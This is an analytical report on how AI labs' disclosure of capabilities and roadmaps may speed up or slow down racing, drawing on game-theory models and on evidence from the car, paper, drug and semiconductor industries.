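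Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, so that skimping on safety has more effect on who wins, the risk is 56 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. In this case, a weak team that cannot see its rival's capabilities takes large risks, so if both teams are weak, the winner will have taken large risks.

### How luck changes the result

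In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two countries. If k₁ and k₂ are the countries' scores, the first country wins with a probability of

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A country whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 88 percent if m is 10.

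In the main example, µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Without luck, the risk is about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public. With luck, private capabilities are more dangerous than public ones when m is below 6 and less dangerous when it is above 6. The case in which countries do not know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than the case in which capabilities are private.

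When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to a country's chance of winning, so two countries that know they are level can be careful. A weak country that can't see how advanced its rival is adjusts less and keeps taking risks. When small leads decide the race, openness leads to the corner-cutting described in the second row of the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are least decisive early in a technology's development and most decisive when a new product is a version of an existing one. Frontier models mostly build on earlier models, so it would be dangerous for closely matched labs to reveal their capabilities. But the labs are not in a single race with one winner, unless one of them is about to gain a permanent lead.

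The risk also rises if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each side still bears the whole slowdown from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version is closer to AI, because a lab in second place can also cause a disaster.

### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

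Khrushchev's boast resembles a false roadmap that provoked a rival instead of deterring it, but it can't explain the whole race. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew the boast was false.

The satellite race is their example of openness provoking a rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. He then made it urgent, and the first American satellite went up four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race.

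These are a few selected cases that also differed in other ways, but they suggest that the size of the gap matters as much as whether a rival can see it, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the other's choice. Neither side can slow down, show that it has done so, and wait for the other to follow. Publicity therefore reveals how strong a rival is but gives neither side a way to cooperate.

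### Stopping in full view

*Racing to Ruin* allows for that kind of response. In its model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using what already exists, and it depends only on the more advanced firm. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose a firm's profit grows by 10 percent with each unit of technology, which takes one unit of time to develop. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike, is 0.02t when the technology has reached level t. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as the growth in profit is greater than the hazard:

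0.10 > 0.02t

The two are equal at t = 5. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop there. A firm that stops at 5 doesn't fear being left behind, because it knows its rival will notice and will no longer find going further worth the danger.

Perfect openness ends the race in this example, but later than both firms would like. If each unit of the rival's technology reduces a firm's profit by 4 percent, then profits grow by only 6 percent when both advance, and they do best to stop together at t = 3. The chance of a disaster by then is 9 percent, compared with 22 percent by t = 5. But if one firm stopped at 3, the other would carry on to 5 alone.

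### Slow news and little trust

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm notices that its rival has stopped only after a delay of uncertain length. In their numerical example, the technology is far more dangerous. If time is measured in years, constant development leads to disaster after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent a year, and firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year.

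Each firm would now stop immediately if it knew the other would too. A firm that stops first falls behind, and remains in danger, until its rival notices and stops as well. If noticing takes more than 15 years on average, stopping first is bad enough that racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium. If it takes less time, the firms always stop eventually. Each would still rather stop second, so they race past the point where both would prefer to stop together, but they overshoot less if they can detect a stop sooner.

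A limit of 15 years is generous when disaster is only a year away, so slow news isn't much of an obstacle by itself. Distrust is a bigger one. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. Call the chance that the rival is willing to stop "trust." If it takes three years on average to detect a stop, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give three zones:

- Below 7.5 percent trust, neither firm ever stops.
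- Between 7.5 and 24 percent, there are two possible outcomes. Firms that are willing to stop either do so together at once or race forever.
- Above 24 percent, a firm may gain by stopping first. Two willing firms can still end up racing forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent trust, the chance is at most 10 percent.

### How faster detection can prevent a stop

The next table shows why faster detection may not always help. It uses the same example, with trust at about 8 percent, and lists what each choice is worth to a firm in years of current profit.

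| Average time to detect a stop | Stop now, when a willing rival will too | Race until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

If each firm can see what the other is doing only after a three-year delay, two willing firms can still agree on a date and both stop. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would mean three more years of danger, so it is slightly worse than stopping on trust.

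When the delay falls to one year, waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped becomes the better choice. But both firms wait, so neither stops and there is nothing to detect. Stopping first is still worse than racing forever, so the race continues until disaster.

At three months, the firms still can't simply stop together, but one can now stop first. That is better than racing forever, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

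The early stop disappears once detection takes less than about 2.3 years, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months. A modest improvement in openness could therefore be worse than no improvement.

This problem arises only in a narrow range of trust, about 7 to 12 percent in the example. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop breaks down. With less than about 5 percent trust, even instant detection does not help.

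### If the danger remains after a stop

These results also depend on the danger ending when development ends. When Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous once it exists, a higher but constant background risk makes firms race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion for a nearly winner-takes-all race, where a larger shared catastrophe leads competitors to deploy AI under a wider range of conditions.

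In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms also race above a certain market size, even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. Proof that one rival had stopped might not be enough to persuade a lab in either position to do the same.

### Pacing instead of stopping

AI labs can slow down and speed up again, which the theoretical model with an irreversible stop leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time. They assume that safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's AI models. There is no danger until the best AI model gets ahead of safety research, and firms that pace keep their models level with that research.

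The figures below use the simplest version, in which the hazard is constant whenever the best model is ahead of safety. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed. As before, a firm's profit grows by 50 percent a year when it races and shrinks by 25 percent a year when its rival races.

The firms' profits grow by 25 percent a year if both race, and by 12.5 percent a year, without danger, if both pace. When the hazard is below 12.5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the risk and pacing cannot last.

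A firm that paces while its rival always races gives up 25 percent a year in growth. When the hazard exceeds 25 percent, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against such a rival, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the two limits, firms may either race or pace. At a hazard of 20 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, pacing is worth 5.7 years of current profit to each firm, compared with 4.0 for racing. But a firm that slows down alone falls behind, so both can get stuck racing even though both would be better off pacing.

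Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the two limits would fall to 5 and 10 percent.

### Models that rivals cannot see yet

Fudenberg and Koh represent labs' unreleased models with a deployment lag, a fixed period during which a new model is hidden, earns no money and poses no danger.

Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen suggests that its rival is pacing too, and races if it discovers otherwise. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the lag, and it keeps that lead after its rival responds because both are then moving at top speed. With a one-year lag, the cheating firm gains six months' worth of top-speed progress.

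Applying their formula to the same example gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year when models are ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 12% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 13% | 2.8 months |
| 14% | 8.4 months |
| 16% | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

Hidden models therefore matter most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a danger of 13 percent, keeping a model secret for a single quarter would be enough to undermine pacing. At 20 percent, cheating is unattractive even if it goes unnoticed for years, because the cheating firm also faces the danger.

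Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through outside evaluators. In their model, a shorter delay never makes cooperation harder, as it can in *Racing to Ruin*, because firms don't doubt that their rival is willing to slow down.

### What a rival has done and what it says it will do

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm is reassured when it sees that its rival has stopped or has been moving slowly enough. A roadmap, by contrast, mostly describes intentions. An inspector could check today whether a firm has trained anything larger since last March, but not whether it will keep a promise to train nothing larger until next March.

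An announced plan could still help when racing and pacing are both possible. Labs that would all like to pace need to settle on a speed and a starting date, and they can do that through nonbinding announcements. But a lab planning to race would make the same promise. In the example with a 20 percent hazard, suppose the deployment lag is one year. A lab that races from the start earns 4.0 years of profit if its rival does the same, and about 4.5 if the rival believes its promise and paces for the first year.

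A roadmap can also reduce trust. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a date but no stated conditions for postponing it. A rival might take a series of such targets as evidence that the lab will continue however great the danger. If that lowered trust from 10 to 5 percent, and detecting a stop took three years, the joint stop in *Racing to Ruin* would no longer be possible. A waiting condition might raise trust, though a rival cannot tell whether the lab will honour it until the condition is met.

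Plans are more useful when they make a lab's later conduct easier to interpret. A lab that releases nothing for six months may have slowed down, or it may be hiding a stronger model. If it had said beforehand how much compute it would use in those months and when it would test its models, someone with access could compare the plan with what happened. Each kept promise would give rivals a little more reason to believe the next one.

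### When a promise of restraint is credible

Some promises are believable before anyone can check whether they have been kept. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A lab that promises to pace its development faces a similar problem.

They distinguish four kinds of cost that might support a promise. The examples in the last column adapt them to AI labs.

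| Kind of cost | When the promiser pays | Possible example for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to abandon |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a facility for safety research |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Annual fees for inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some by keeping the promise | A deposit that it gets back if it paces |

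Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint. A country that intends to exploit its advantage gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it would pay them too. The same is true of a lab that intends to race. A lab's willingness to pay for inspections therefore proves little about its intentions, although inspections are still worth paying for because of what the inspectors find.

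Tied hands and reducible costs can work because a lab loses heavily by breaking its promise. A deposit need not be enormous. The formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that, with a hazard of 14 percent and a lag of one year, a lab gains about 19 percent of a year's profit by secretly abandoning pacing. A slightly larger deposit, forfeited when rivals found out, would remove the temptation.

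That calculation assumes an ordinary commercial gain. Patell and Guest warn of a "power shift problem", in which a promise made now has to remain credible after whoever made it has become much more powerful. Losing a fifth of a year's profit would not deter a lab that expected to dominate the industry permanently, and such a lab might no longer need its reputation.

They also describe a type shift problem, where the promiser's aims may change. A chief executive may sincerely intend to slow down and then leave, or face new investors who want faster growth. Rivals therefore have to judge whether the promise will hold if the company's leaders or investors change.

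The strongest kind of promise is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the ability to break it. For example, a lab might give up the chips it would need to race. Others would have to confirm that the systems they know about are within the agreed limits and that no other systems exist. Patell and Guest consider both hard to verify, and the second is again the problem of hidden internal models.

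However, Patell and Guest point out that even a partly credible promise may be enough to prevent a conflict, because other countries may already be unsure whether the United States could gain a decisive advantage or would abuse it. The promise may also need to last only until circumstances change. In the example with a three-year detection time, raising trust from 5 to 10 percent would make a joint stop possible. The firms would still have to agree on when to stop, and neither would be willing to stop first.

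## What rivals did after announcements in other industries

Economists have measured how companies respond to competitors' announcements in several industries. The best evidence comes from car makers, paper companies and drug developers. (The software data of Bayus, Jain and Rao show how late products were, but not what rivals did about the announced dates.)

All these studies face the difficulty that a competitor's announcement can reveal something about both the competitor and the market the two companies serve, and these two kinds of news often call for opposite responses.

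Suppose Ford and General Motors (GM) sell identical cars that cost $3,000 each to make. The price is $15,000 minus $100 for every thousand cars the two companies produce together. Each does best by making 40,000 cars if the other does the same. Ford then announces that it will make 46,000.

| Reason for Ford's increase | GM's best output |
|---|---|
| Ford has cut its costs to $2,100 a car | 37,000 |
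| Customers will now pay $1,800 more at any level of output | 46,000 |

If Ford announces that it will make more cars because its costs have fallen, the extra cars push the price down and GM should make fewer. But if Ford is expanding because demand has risen, GM should expand too. Someone who sees GM expand after the announcement might think Ford provoked it, when GM was responding to the news of higher demand. If Ford's costs have fallen and demand has also risen, GM's two responses may cancel out, and the announcement will seem to have had no effect.

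### Car makers' production plans

For decades, US car makers gave the trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* their monthly production plans up to six months ahead and kept revising them until the month was over. *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (Doyle and Snyder, 1999) compares almost 7,000 of these plans with what GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors produced between 1965 and 1995. The companies could change their plans freely, and output fell short of them by an average of almost 6 percent.

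Carmakers still responded to rivals' production plans. For every 1,000 cars that Ford added to its first plan for a month, GM raised its own next plan by 196. Because GM was about twice Ford's size, a 10 percent increase in Ford's plan raised GM's by about 1 percent. An extra 1,000 cars in GM's plan a month ahead also raised Ford's actual production by 86. GM and Chrysler did not respond to each other's plans.

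Shared news about demand would produce this pattern. To see how car makers responded when something affected only a competitor, Doyle and Snyder looked at strikes, which stop one company's production but reveal little about how many cars people want. When strikes cut Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month, GM made about 33,000 more than its earlier plans implied, whereas it cut its output when Ford merely announced a low plan.

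The contrast with strikes is good evidence that the plans carried news about demand. Rivalry may still have had an effect, but the news about demand outweighed it. Ford and GM may instead have learned the same news from other sources at different times. Doyle and Snyder reply that each company followed the other, so neither was simply quicker to learn. But GM might have heard some news first and Ford other news. Doyle and Snyder also couldn't rule out that the companies were colluding.

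A car maker that announced a high production plan to frighten its competitors into making fewer cars would have led them to make more. Announcements of AI data centres might have a similar effect. If a lab says it will spend $100 billion on computing power, competitors may conclude that it has seen strong customer demand and build more themselves.

### Paper mills that were never built

A company can announce a new paper mill long before it has to pay for most of it. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) examines why companies in eleven branches of the North American industry completed some announced expansions and abandoned others. One reason companies abandoned projects was that competitors had since announced projects they hadn't expected.

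The table applies the estimates in a supplement by Christensen and Caves to a project that would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of being abandoned.

| What changes | New chance of abandonment |
|---|---|
| Competitors announce one unexpected project | 12% |
| They announce one in the same region | 15% |
| They announce three in the same region | 33% |
| The company gives no date for its own project | 77% |

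These estimates account for demand growth and how fully companies used their existing mills. Competitors' projects made companies less likely to finish their own, which points to rivalry. If those projects had mainly signaled strong demand, they should have made companies more likely to finish, as faster demand growth did. Paper prices were highly sensitive to spare capacity, so a company that expected several new mills nearby had good reason to cancel its own.

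Competitors' announcements led companies to cancel projects only in the less concentrated branches, where many companies shared the market. In concentrated branches, an unexpected announcement by a competitor made a company more likely to finish its own project.

There are at least two possible explanations. With only a few companies in the market, each may know the others' plans well, so a surprise expansion could mean that demand is stronger than anyone thought. Alternatively, a large company may refuse to give up market share to a competitor it will face for decades. The estimates can't distinguish a response to news about demand from a response to the rival itself. In either case, announcing a mill did not keep competitors out of markets dominated by a few large companies.

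Leaving out a date had a much larger effect on abandonment than competition did. Many undated projects were probably ideas on which companies had spent little, so their high rate of abandonment doesn't prove that announcing a date makes a company more likely to finish a project. Competitors would still have been right to pay more attention to dated plans. Small companies announced more than their share of projects and were more likely to abandon them. A company's record of finishing earlier projects had no clear effect, although Christensen and Caves had no information on those records from before 1977.

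### Strong and weak rivals in drug development

Drug developers have to register their clinical trials publicly, so competitors learn when a company begins testing a drug on people. This usually means the drug has passed its laboratory tests. Zhang examined how much companies spent on research in an area of medicine after competitors disclosed new early-phase trials there. The disclosures reduced a company's investment when the competitor was strong and increased it when the competitor was weak.

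Trials by strong competitors deterred other companies from investing, which is hard to explain if those companies were learning only about the science. A trial by a leading company should be at least as good a sign that the area is promising as a trial by a weak one, so they would have invested more after both. They seem to have concluded that they would probably lose to the strong competitor.

A company might respond to a weak competitor because it learns from the trial that the area is promising, or because it sees a lead that it can overturn, as Lab B does when it is two months behind. Zhang found that the company's own strength and the relevance of the disclosure also affected the response.

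Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, separate learning from rivalry more directly. They looked at Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in a few hundred patients, and distinguished drugs with a similar mechanism of action, which affect the body in a similar way, from drugs in the same therapeutic class, which compete for the same patients. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in other companies' successes or failures changed the probability that a company would start its own Phase 2 trial.

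| Other companies' drugs | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Similar mechanism | Up 1.65 percentage points | Down 1.17 points |
| Same therapeutic class | Down 1.08 points | Up 1.86 points |

Drug companies responded to the same kind of announcement in opposite ways, depending on what they learned from it. They could take a rival's success with a similar mechanism as a sign that their own drug may work too, and a success in the same class as a sign that the rival may take the patients. The news that matters to both companies is about the science rather than demand, since companies already know roughly how many people have a disease.

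An AI announcement often combines both kinds of news. When a lab publishes results from a model that can work alone for days, competitors learn that such a model is possible, which encourages them to build one. They also learn that the lab may win the customers who want it. Frontier labs train their models in similar ways, so the encouragement is probably stronger than it would be for two drug companies using unrelated methods.

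Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion about patents. In their model, a leading company can announce that it has applied for a patent without revealing how the invention works. A competitor then learns that the leader's research succeeded, but also that it might infringe the patent if it develops something similar. If the two companies' research is very different, the leader's success is only weak evidence of the competitor's own chances, and the risk of infringement deters the competitor. If their research is very similar, the competitor becomes so optimistic that it starts a project it would otherwise have skipped.

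As the model predicts, US companies issued more press releases about patent applications in industries where companies' research was less alike. Angenendt and Ganglmair used the similarity of companies' products to estimate how similar their research was. The evidence is indirect because it shows when companies chose to announce, not how competitors reacted, but it suggests that companies expect an announcement to provoke competitors working on the same thing.

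### Waiting for a competitor's results

Openness about research can also slow a whole industry. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its rules on publishing clinical trial results in 2017, the share of completed Phase 2 trials with results published within two years rose from 68 to 78 percent. Most of the increase came from failed or inconclusive trials, which companies had been more likely to withhold.

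After the change, drug development slowed, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The median length of a Phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to below 50 percent. Among cancer trials that had been running for two years, the average number of active sites fell from about eight to fewer than four.

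To see why companies might wait, suppose company A will finish testing a drug in a year. Company B can test a competing drug for $20 million. Each drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and the outcomes are independent. A working drug will earn B $80 million if A's fails and $20 million if A's succeeds.

If B starts immediately, its expected profit is $5 million. If A must publish its results, B can wait and start only if A fails. B's expected profit is then $10 million, less whatever it loses from a year's delay. B has even more reason to wait if the two drugs work in a similar way, because it could also learn from A's result whether its own drug is likely to succeed. If A can keep its results secret, B gains nothing by waiting and might as well start now.

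Cunningham and colleagues found that from 2017, when companies could expect to see the results of related trials, they were less likely to start a trial if many of those trials had finished but not yet reported. This pattern did not appear before 2017. A comparison of trials before and after 2017 can't prove on its own that the rule caused the delay, since costs or trial methods might have changed too. But higher costs alone would not explain why companies delayed most when results were due.

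An earlier US law, passed in 2007, had a similar effect. It required drug companies to publish the results of many clinical trials. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*) found that companies then suspended more drug projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they learned from others' failures.

These findings are some of the most encouraging evidence that openness could ease an AI race, but they concern results rather than plans. When a registered trial has a known end date, competitors know how long to wait for its result, whereas an AI lab's roadmap may promise a result that never comes. A delay also matters more in AI, because a drug can earn money for years, while rivals may overtake a frontier model within months. A lab might wait for a competitor's result before starting a large and uncertain training run, but it probably won't wait to improve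 the model it already sells.

### Saying less after a competitor succeeds

Competition can also change how much companies are willing to reveal. When the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart risks, Pfizer stopped its existing trials of Celebrex, a competing drug, and began testing the drug's safety. Pfizer could have done so earlier if Merck had published what it knew. A company that expects competitors to use its results this way has a reason to keep them private.

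Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, tested whether companies publish less when competition increases. The study compared clinical trials begun between 2007 and 2019 for diseases in which the FDA had recently approved a competitor's important new drug with trials for diseases in which it had not yet done so. After an approval, the share of trials whose results were published within two years fell from about 41 to 36 percent, a relative decline of 13 percent. The later journal version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, reports the same 13 percent decline.

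The timing of approvals helps rule out a common cause, such as growing demand for treatments. The FDA took an average of 226 days to review these drugs, but the time varied so widely that companies could not predict when a competitor would win approval. Publication rates also showed no sign of falling in the years before an approval.

Even when an approval's timing is unpredictable, the news itself could lead a company to decide that publishing is no longer worth the trouble because doctors now have a better drug. Kao also checked whether companies had been running worse trials, and found that their drugs were as likely as before to advance to the next stage. Companies withheld results from both successful and unsuccessful trials, so they weren't only hiding bad news. They most likely withheld results for fear of helping competitors, though they may have had other reasons too.

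US law required companies to publish many of these trial results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. But the FDA did not issue its first notice of non-compliance until April 2021, and only about 30 percent of the trials in Kao's data had reported results within two years. Enforcement would be even weaker for a voluntary promise by AI labs to disclose their progress. The labs would also be most tempted to break the promise just after a competitor moved ahead, when others would most want to know how they were responding.

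### What managers say they do

Company records rarely show why managers responded to a competitor, so marketing researchers have asked the managers. *New Product Announcement Signals and Incumbent Reactions* (Robertson, Eliashberg and Rymon, 1995) is a field study, conducted with managers in the United States and Britain, of what makes an established company react to a product a competitor has announced but not yet launched.

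A later study of product launches, *Launch decisions and competitive reactions* (2002), found that companies responded more strongly when they thought the competitor was hostile or committed to the product. They responded faster when they expected the product to affect them seriously.

The finding about commitment conflicts with the usual argument for deterrence, in which a competitor gives up because it sees that the announcer won't. This may be because these companies were already selling in the market when the new product arrived. They couldn't avoid the competition by staying out, so a committed opponent gave them more reason to fight. Frontier labs are in much the same position.

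Managers may also think that fast responses work better. In *Incumbent Defense Strategies Against New Product Entry* (Gatignon, Robertson and Fein, 1995), managers rated companies' defenses against new products as more successful when they were fast and less successful when they were broad. A manager who believes this will want to answer an announcement quickly with one or two changes, such as a lower price or an earlier release.

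Surveys are the weakest evidence for telling whether a company reacted to a rival's announcement or to news that both companies had. A manager may remember cutting prices because of a competitor's product, when customers had already begun asking for something better. Managers also judge their own success generously and may forget the announcements they ignored. Their answers show what they notice in an announcement better than they show how much it changes their behaviour.

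### How frontier AI compares

These industries suggest five features that help decide how competitors respond.

Market concentration is the hardest factor to apply to AI. Only a few labs compete at the frontier, which makes them more like the concentrated branches of the paper industry, where surprise announcements encouraged companies to finish their projects. The hundreds of smaller companies that build applications on the labs' models are more like the crowded branches, and an announcement by a large lab could well make them cancel their projects.

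How much of a project's cost is sunk depends on its stage. A lab has little reason to switch off a data centre that is already running, but the paper companies' undated projects suggest that labs will quietly drop many planned ones whatever their competitors do.

Whether rivals can overtake the leader probably matters most when the news is about progress. Drug developers backed off when they faced strong competitors, but the top AI labs overtake one another so often that few would regard a competitor as permanently stronger. The labs also use similar methods, so a competitor's success is evidence that their own research may work.

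Competitors can verify a plan informally. Nobody audited the car makers' plans, but competitors could compare them with actual production every month, and a plan that proved nearly accurate would have made the next one more believable. Investors also seem to judge announcements by the evidence behind them. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* found that they valued announcements of future products that came with evidence and ignored those that a company could easily reverse. Competitors can test a released AI model on the day it comes out, but they have no similar monthly check on AI labs' targets for 2028.

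The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Feature | What happened in other industries | Frontier AI | Likely response of another frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Paper companies cancelled projects in crowded markets and finished them in concentrated ones | High among frontier labs, low among companies building applications | Continues with its own project |
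| Sunk cost | Paper companies abandoned many projects that had no date | High for data centres in use, low for those still being planned | Keeps using its chips but may reconsider a new site |
| Contestable lead | Drug developers invested less after news from strong rivals and more after news from weak ones | High, because leads usually last only months | Speeds up |
| Similar research | Success with a similar drug led other companies to start trials | High | Tries the method that worked |
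| Verifiability | Car makers responded to plans that they could soon check against production | Low for distant targets, high for released models | Responds more to demonstrated progress than to dates |

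## Shared schedules in semiconductors and the law on signalling to competitors

American car makers and paper companies announced their own plans and left competitors to react. In the 1990s, competing chip makers went further and wrote a shared timetable. They used it to speed up, though a shared timetable could also slow an industry down, because a company that trusts it has less reason to fear that a rival will move early.

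### How the chip roadmap came about

Chip makers measure progress in generations called nodes. Each node shrinks the smallest features on a chip to about 70 percent of their previous width, so roughly twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years.

By 1987 American chip makers were losing ground to Japanese ones. The US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American companies with a budget of $200 million a year. William Spencer took charge of SEMATECH in 1992. Under him, according to Flamm (2009) in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, it adopted a new strategy to cut the time between nodes, or generations of chip manufacturing technology, from three years to two. A roadmap for the whole industry was central to that strategy.

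ITRS (2001), a later edition of the roadmap, dates the first national version to 1992 and its successors to 1994 and 1997. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, coordinated the work. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government took part, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). They set dated targets for the size of chip features over the next 15 years and described the new manufacturing technology needed to meet them. They also identified "showstoppers", unsolved problems that could delay the whole schedule, so that companies could put more research into them. Each company still decided what chips to sell and what to charge.

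Suppliers gained the most obvious benefit from common dates. A new node needs new machines for printing patterns, new light-sensitive chemicals and much else, usually from different companies, and none of it is useful until the rest is ready. If a machine maker could be ready in 1997 but expects the chemicals in 1999, it has no reason to hurry. If the chemical company also expects the machines in 1999, both will be late. A common date of 1997 gives each a reason to be ready by then. The two suppliers can believe each other's announcements because neither would gain by misleading the other, which isn't true of two labs competing for the same customers.

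The roadmap became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined. By then, the best suppliers were spread around the world and the industry was approaching physical limits. *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* explains that an insulating layer inside each transistor was due to shrink to the thickness of one molecule by 2005. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated the pace of new technology in such detail.

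### Dates that companies tried to beat

An early version of the roadmap scheduled 0.25-micrometre features for 1998 and 0.18-micrometre features for 2001. The 0.25 generation arrived a year early. The 1997 edition then scheduled the 0.18 generation two years after the 0.25 generation instead of three, and within two years the roadmap reported that the industry was ahead of that schedule too.

We would expect this if companies treated the dates as targets to beat. When every company plans to reach a node in 1998, reaching it then gives none of them a lead, so a company that wants a lead has to get there earlier. But the evidence is indirect. SEMATECH had wanted two-year intervals since 1992, so some of the companies behind the three-year schedule of 1994 were already trying to move faster than it.

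Prices also fell faster. Flamm calculates that after adjusting for quality, microprocessor prices fell by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. For the most common type of memory chip, the annual decline grew from 8 to 53 percent. However, it also grew for power transistors, from less than 1 percent to about 10 percent, even though they don't depend on the newest node. Something other than the roadmap was probably pushing prices down across the industry.

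Competition is the most likely explanation for the faster pace. Flamm notes that competitive pressure was growing around the world and that introducing technology faster was a logical response. IRDS (2023), the roadmap's successor, reports that Intel cut the time between new processors from four years in the 1980s to one year. The two-year cycle wasn't entirely new. *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* reports that the number of transistors on logic chips was already doubling every two years in 1992, though some of that growth could have come from larger chips.

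Competition gave companies a motive to move faster, but no chip maker could reach a node before its suppliers did. The roadmap probably helped companies speed up by giving suppliers a schedule they could meet. It is impossible to measure how much difference this made, because there was no similar industry without a roadmap for comparison.

### Why nobody slowed down

Each node cost more to develop than the last, and some people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace to improve profits. Flamm wrote in 2009 that these calls had gone unanswered. A company could not easily slow down when its rivals might well keep going and beat it to market.

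Suppose two chip makers each choose between releasing a new node every two years and every three years. The table shows what one of them earns.

| Company's choice | Rival takes three years | Rival takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Two years | $5 billion | $4 billion |

Both companies would be better off if they each took three years per step. But a company loses so much by being left behind that it should slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A timetable with two-year steps makes it hard to be that sure. A timetable with three-year steps might provide that confidence, but the 1994 one did not, perhaps because so many companies knew that SEMATECH wanted two-year steps.

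The dates were also poorly suited to slowing anyone down because, like most release dates, they discouraged companies from being late but not from being early. Labs that shared an ordinary schedule with the suppliers of their chips and electricity would probably speed up, as the chip makers did.

The faster pace was not permanent. Allan (2010), presenting work on the roadmap's 2009 edition, included a return to a three-year cycle for flash memory.

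### Nvidia's schedule and AMD's

Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips that many AI companies use, publish separate roadmaps but now promise new products at the same pace. Nvidia used to release a new generation of AI chips about every two years. In October 2023 it showed investors a yearly schedule, and in June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented it at a trade show in Taipei. AMD announced its own yearly schedule at the same show a day later.

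| Year | Nvidia's plan, March 2025 | AMD's plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin | MI400 series |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | MI500 |
| 2028 | Feynman | MI600 |

AMD's later dates come from *AMD Instinct und Helios* (Günsch), which adds that AMD also plans to update its Helios racks, cabinets filled with these chips, every year. AMD clearly wants buyers to compare it with Nvidia generation by generation. *AMD unveils AI GPU to challenge Nvidia's Rubin* (Patrizio, 2026) presents AMD's new chip this way.

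Nvidia's roadmap evidently didn't deter AMD, but it is harder to say whether it made AMD move faster. AMD could not have redesigned its plans overnight in June 2024, though it had known about Nvidia's yearly schedule for eight months. Demand for AI chips had also soared since late 2022, giving both companies a reason to hurry. As with the car makers, AMD may have been responding to the customers it shared with its rival rather than to the rival itself.

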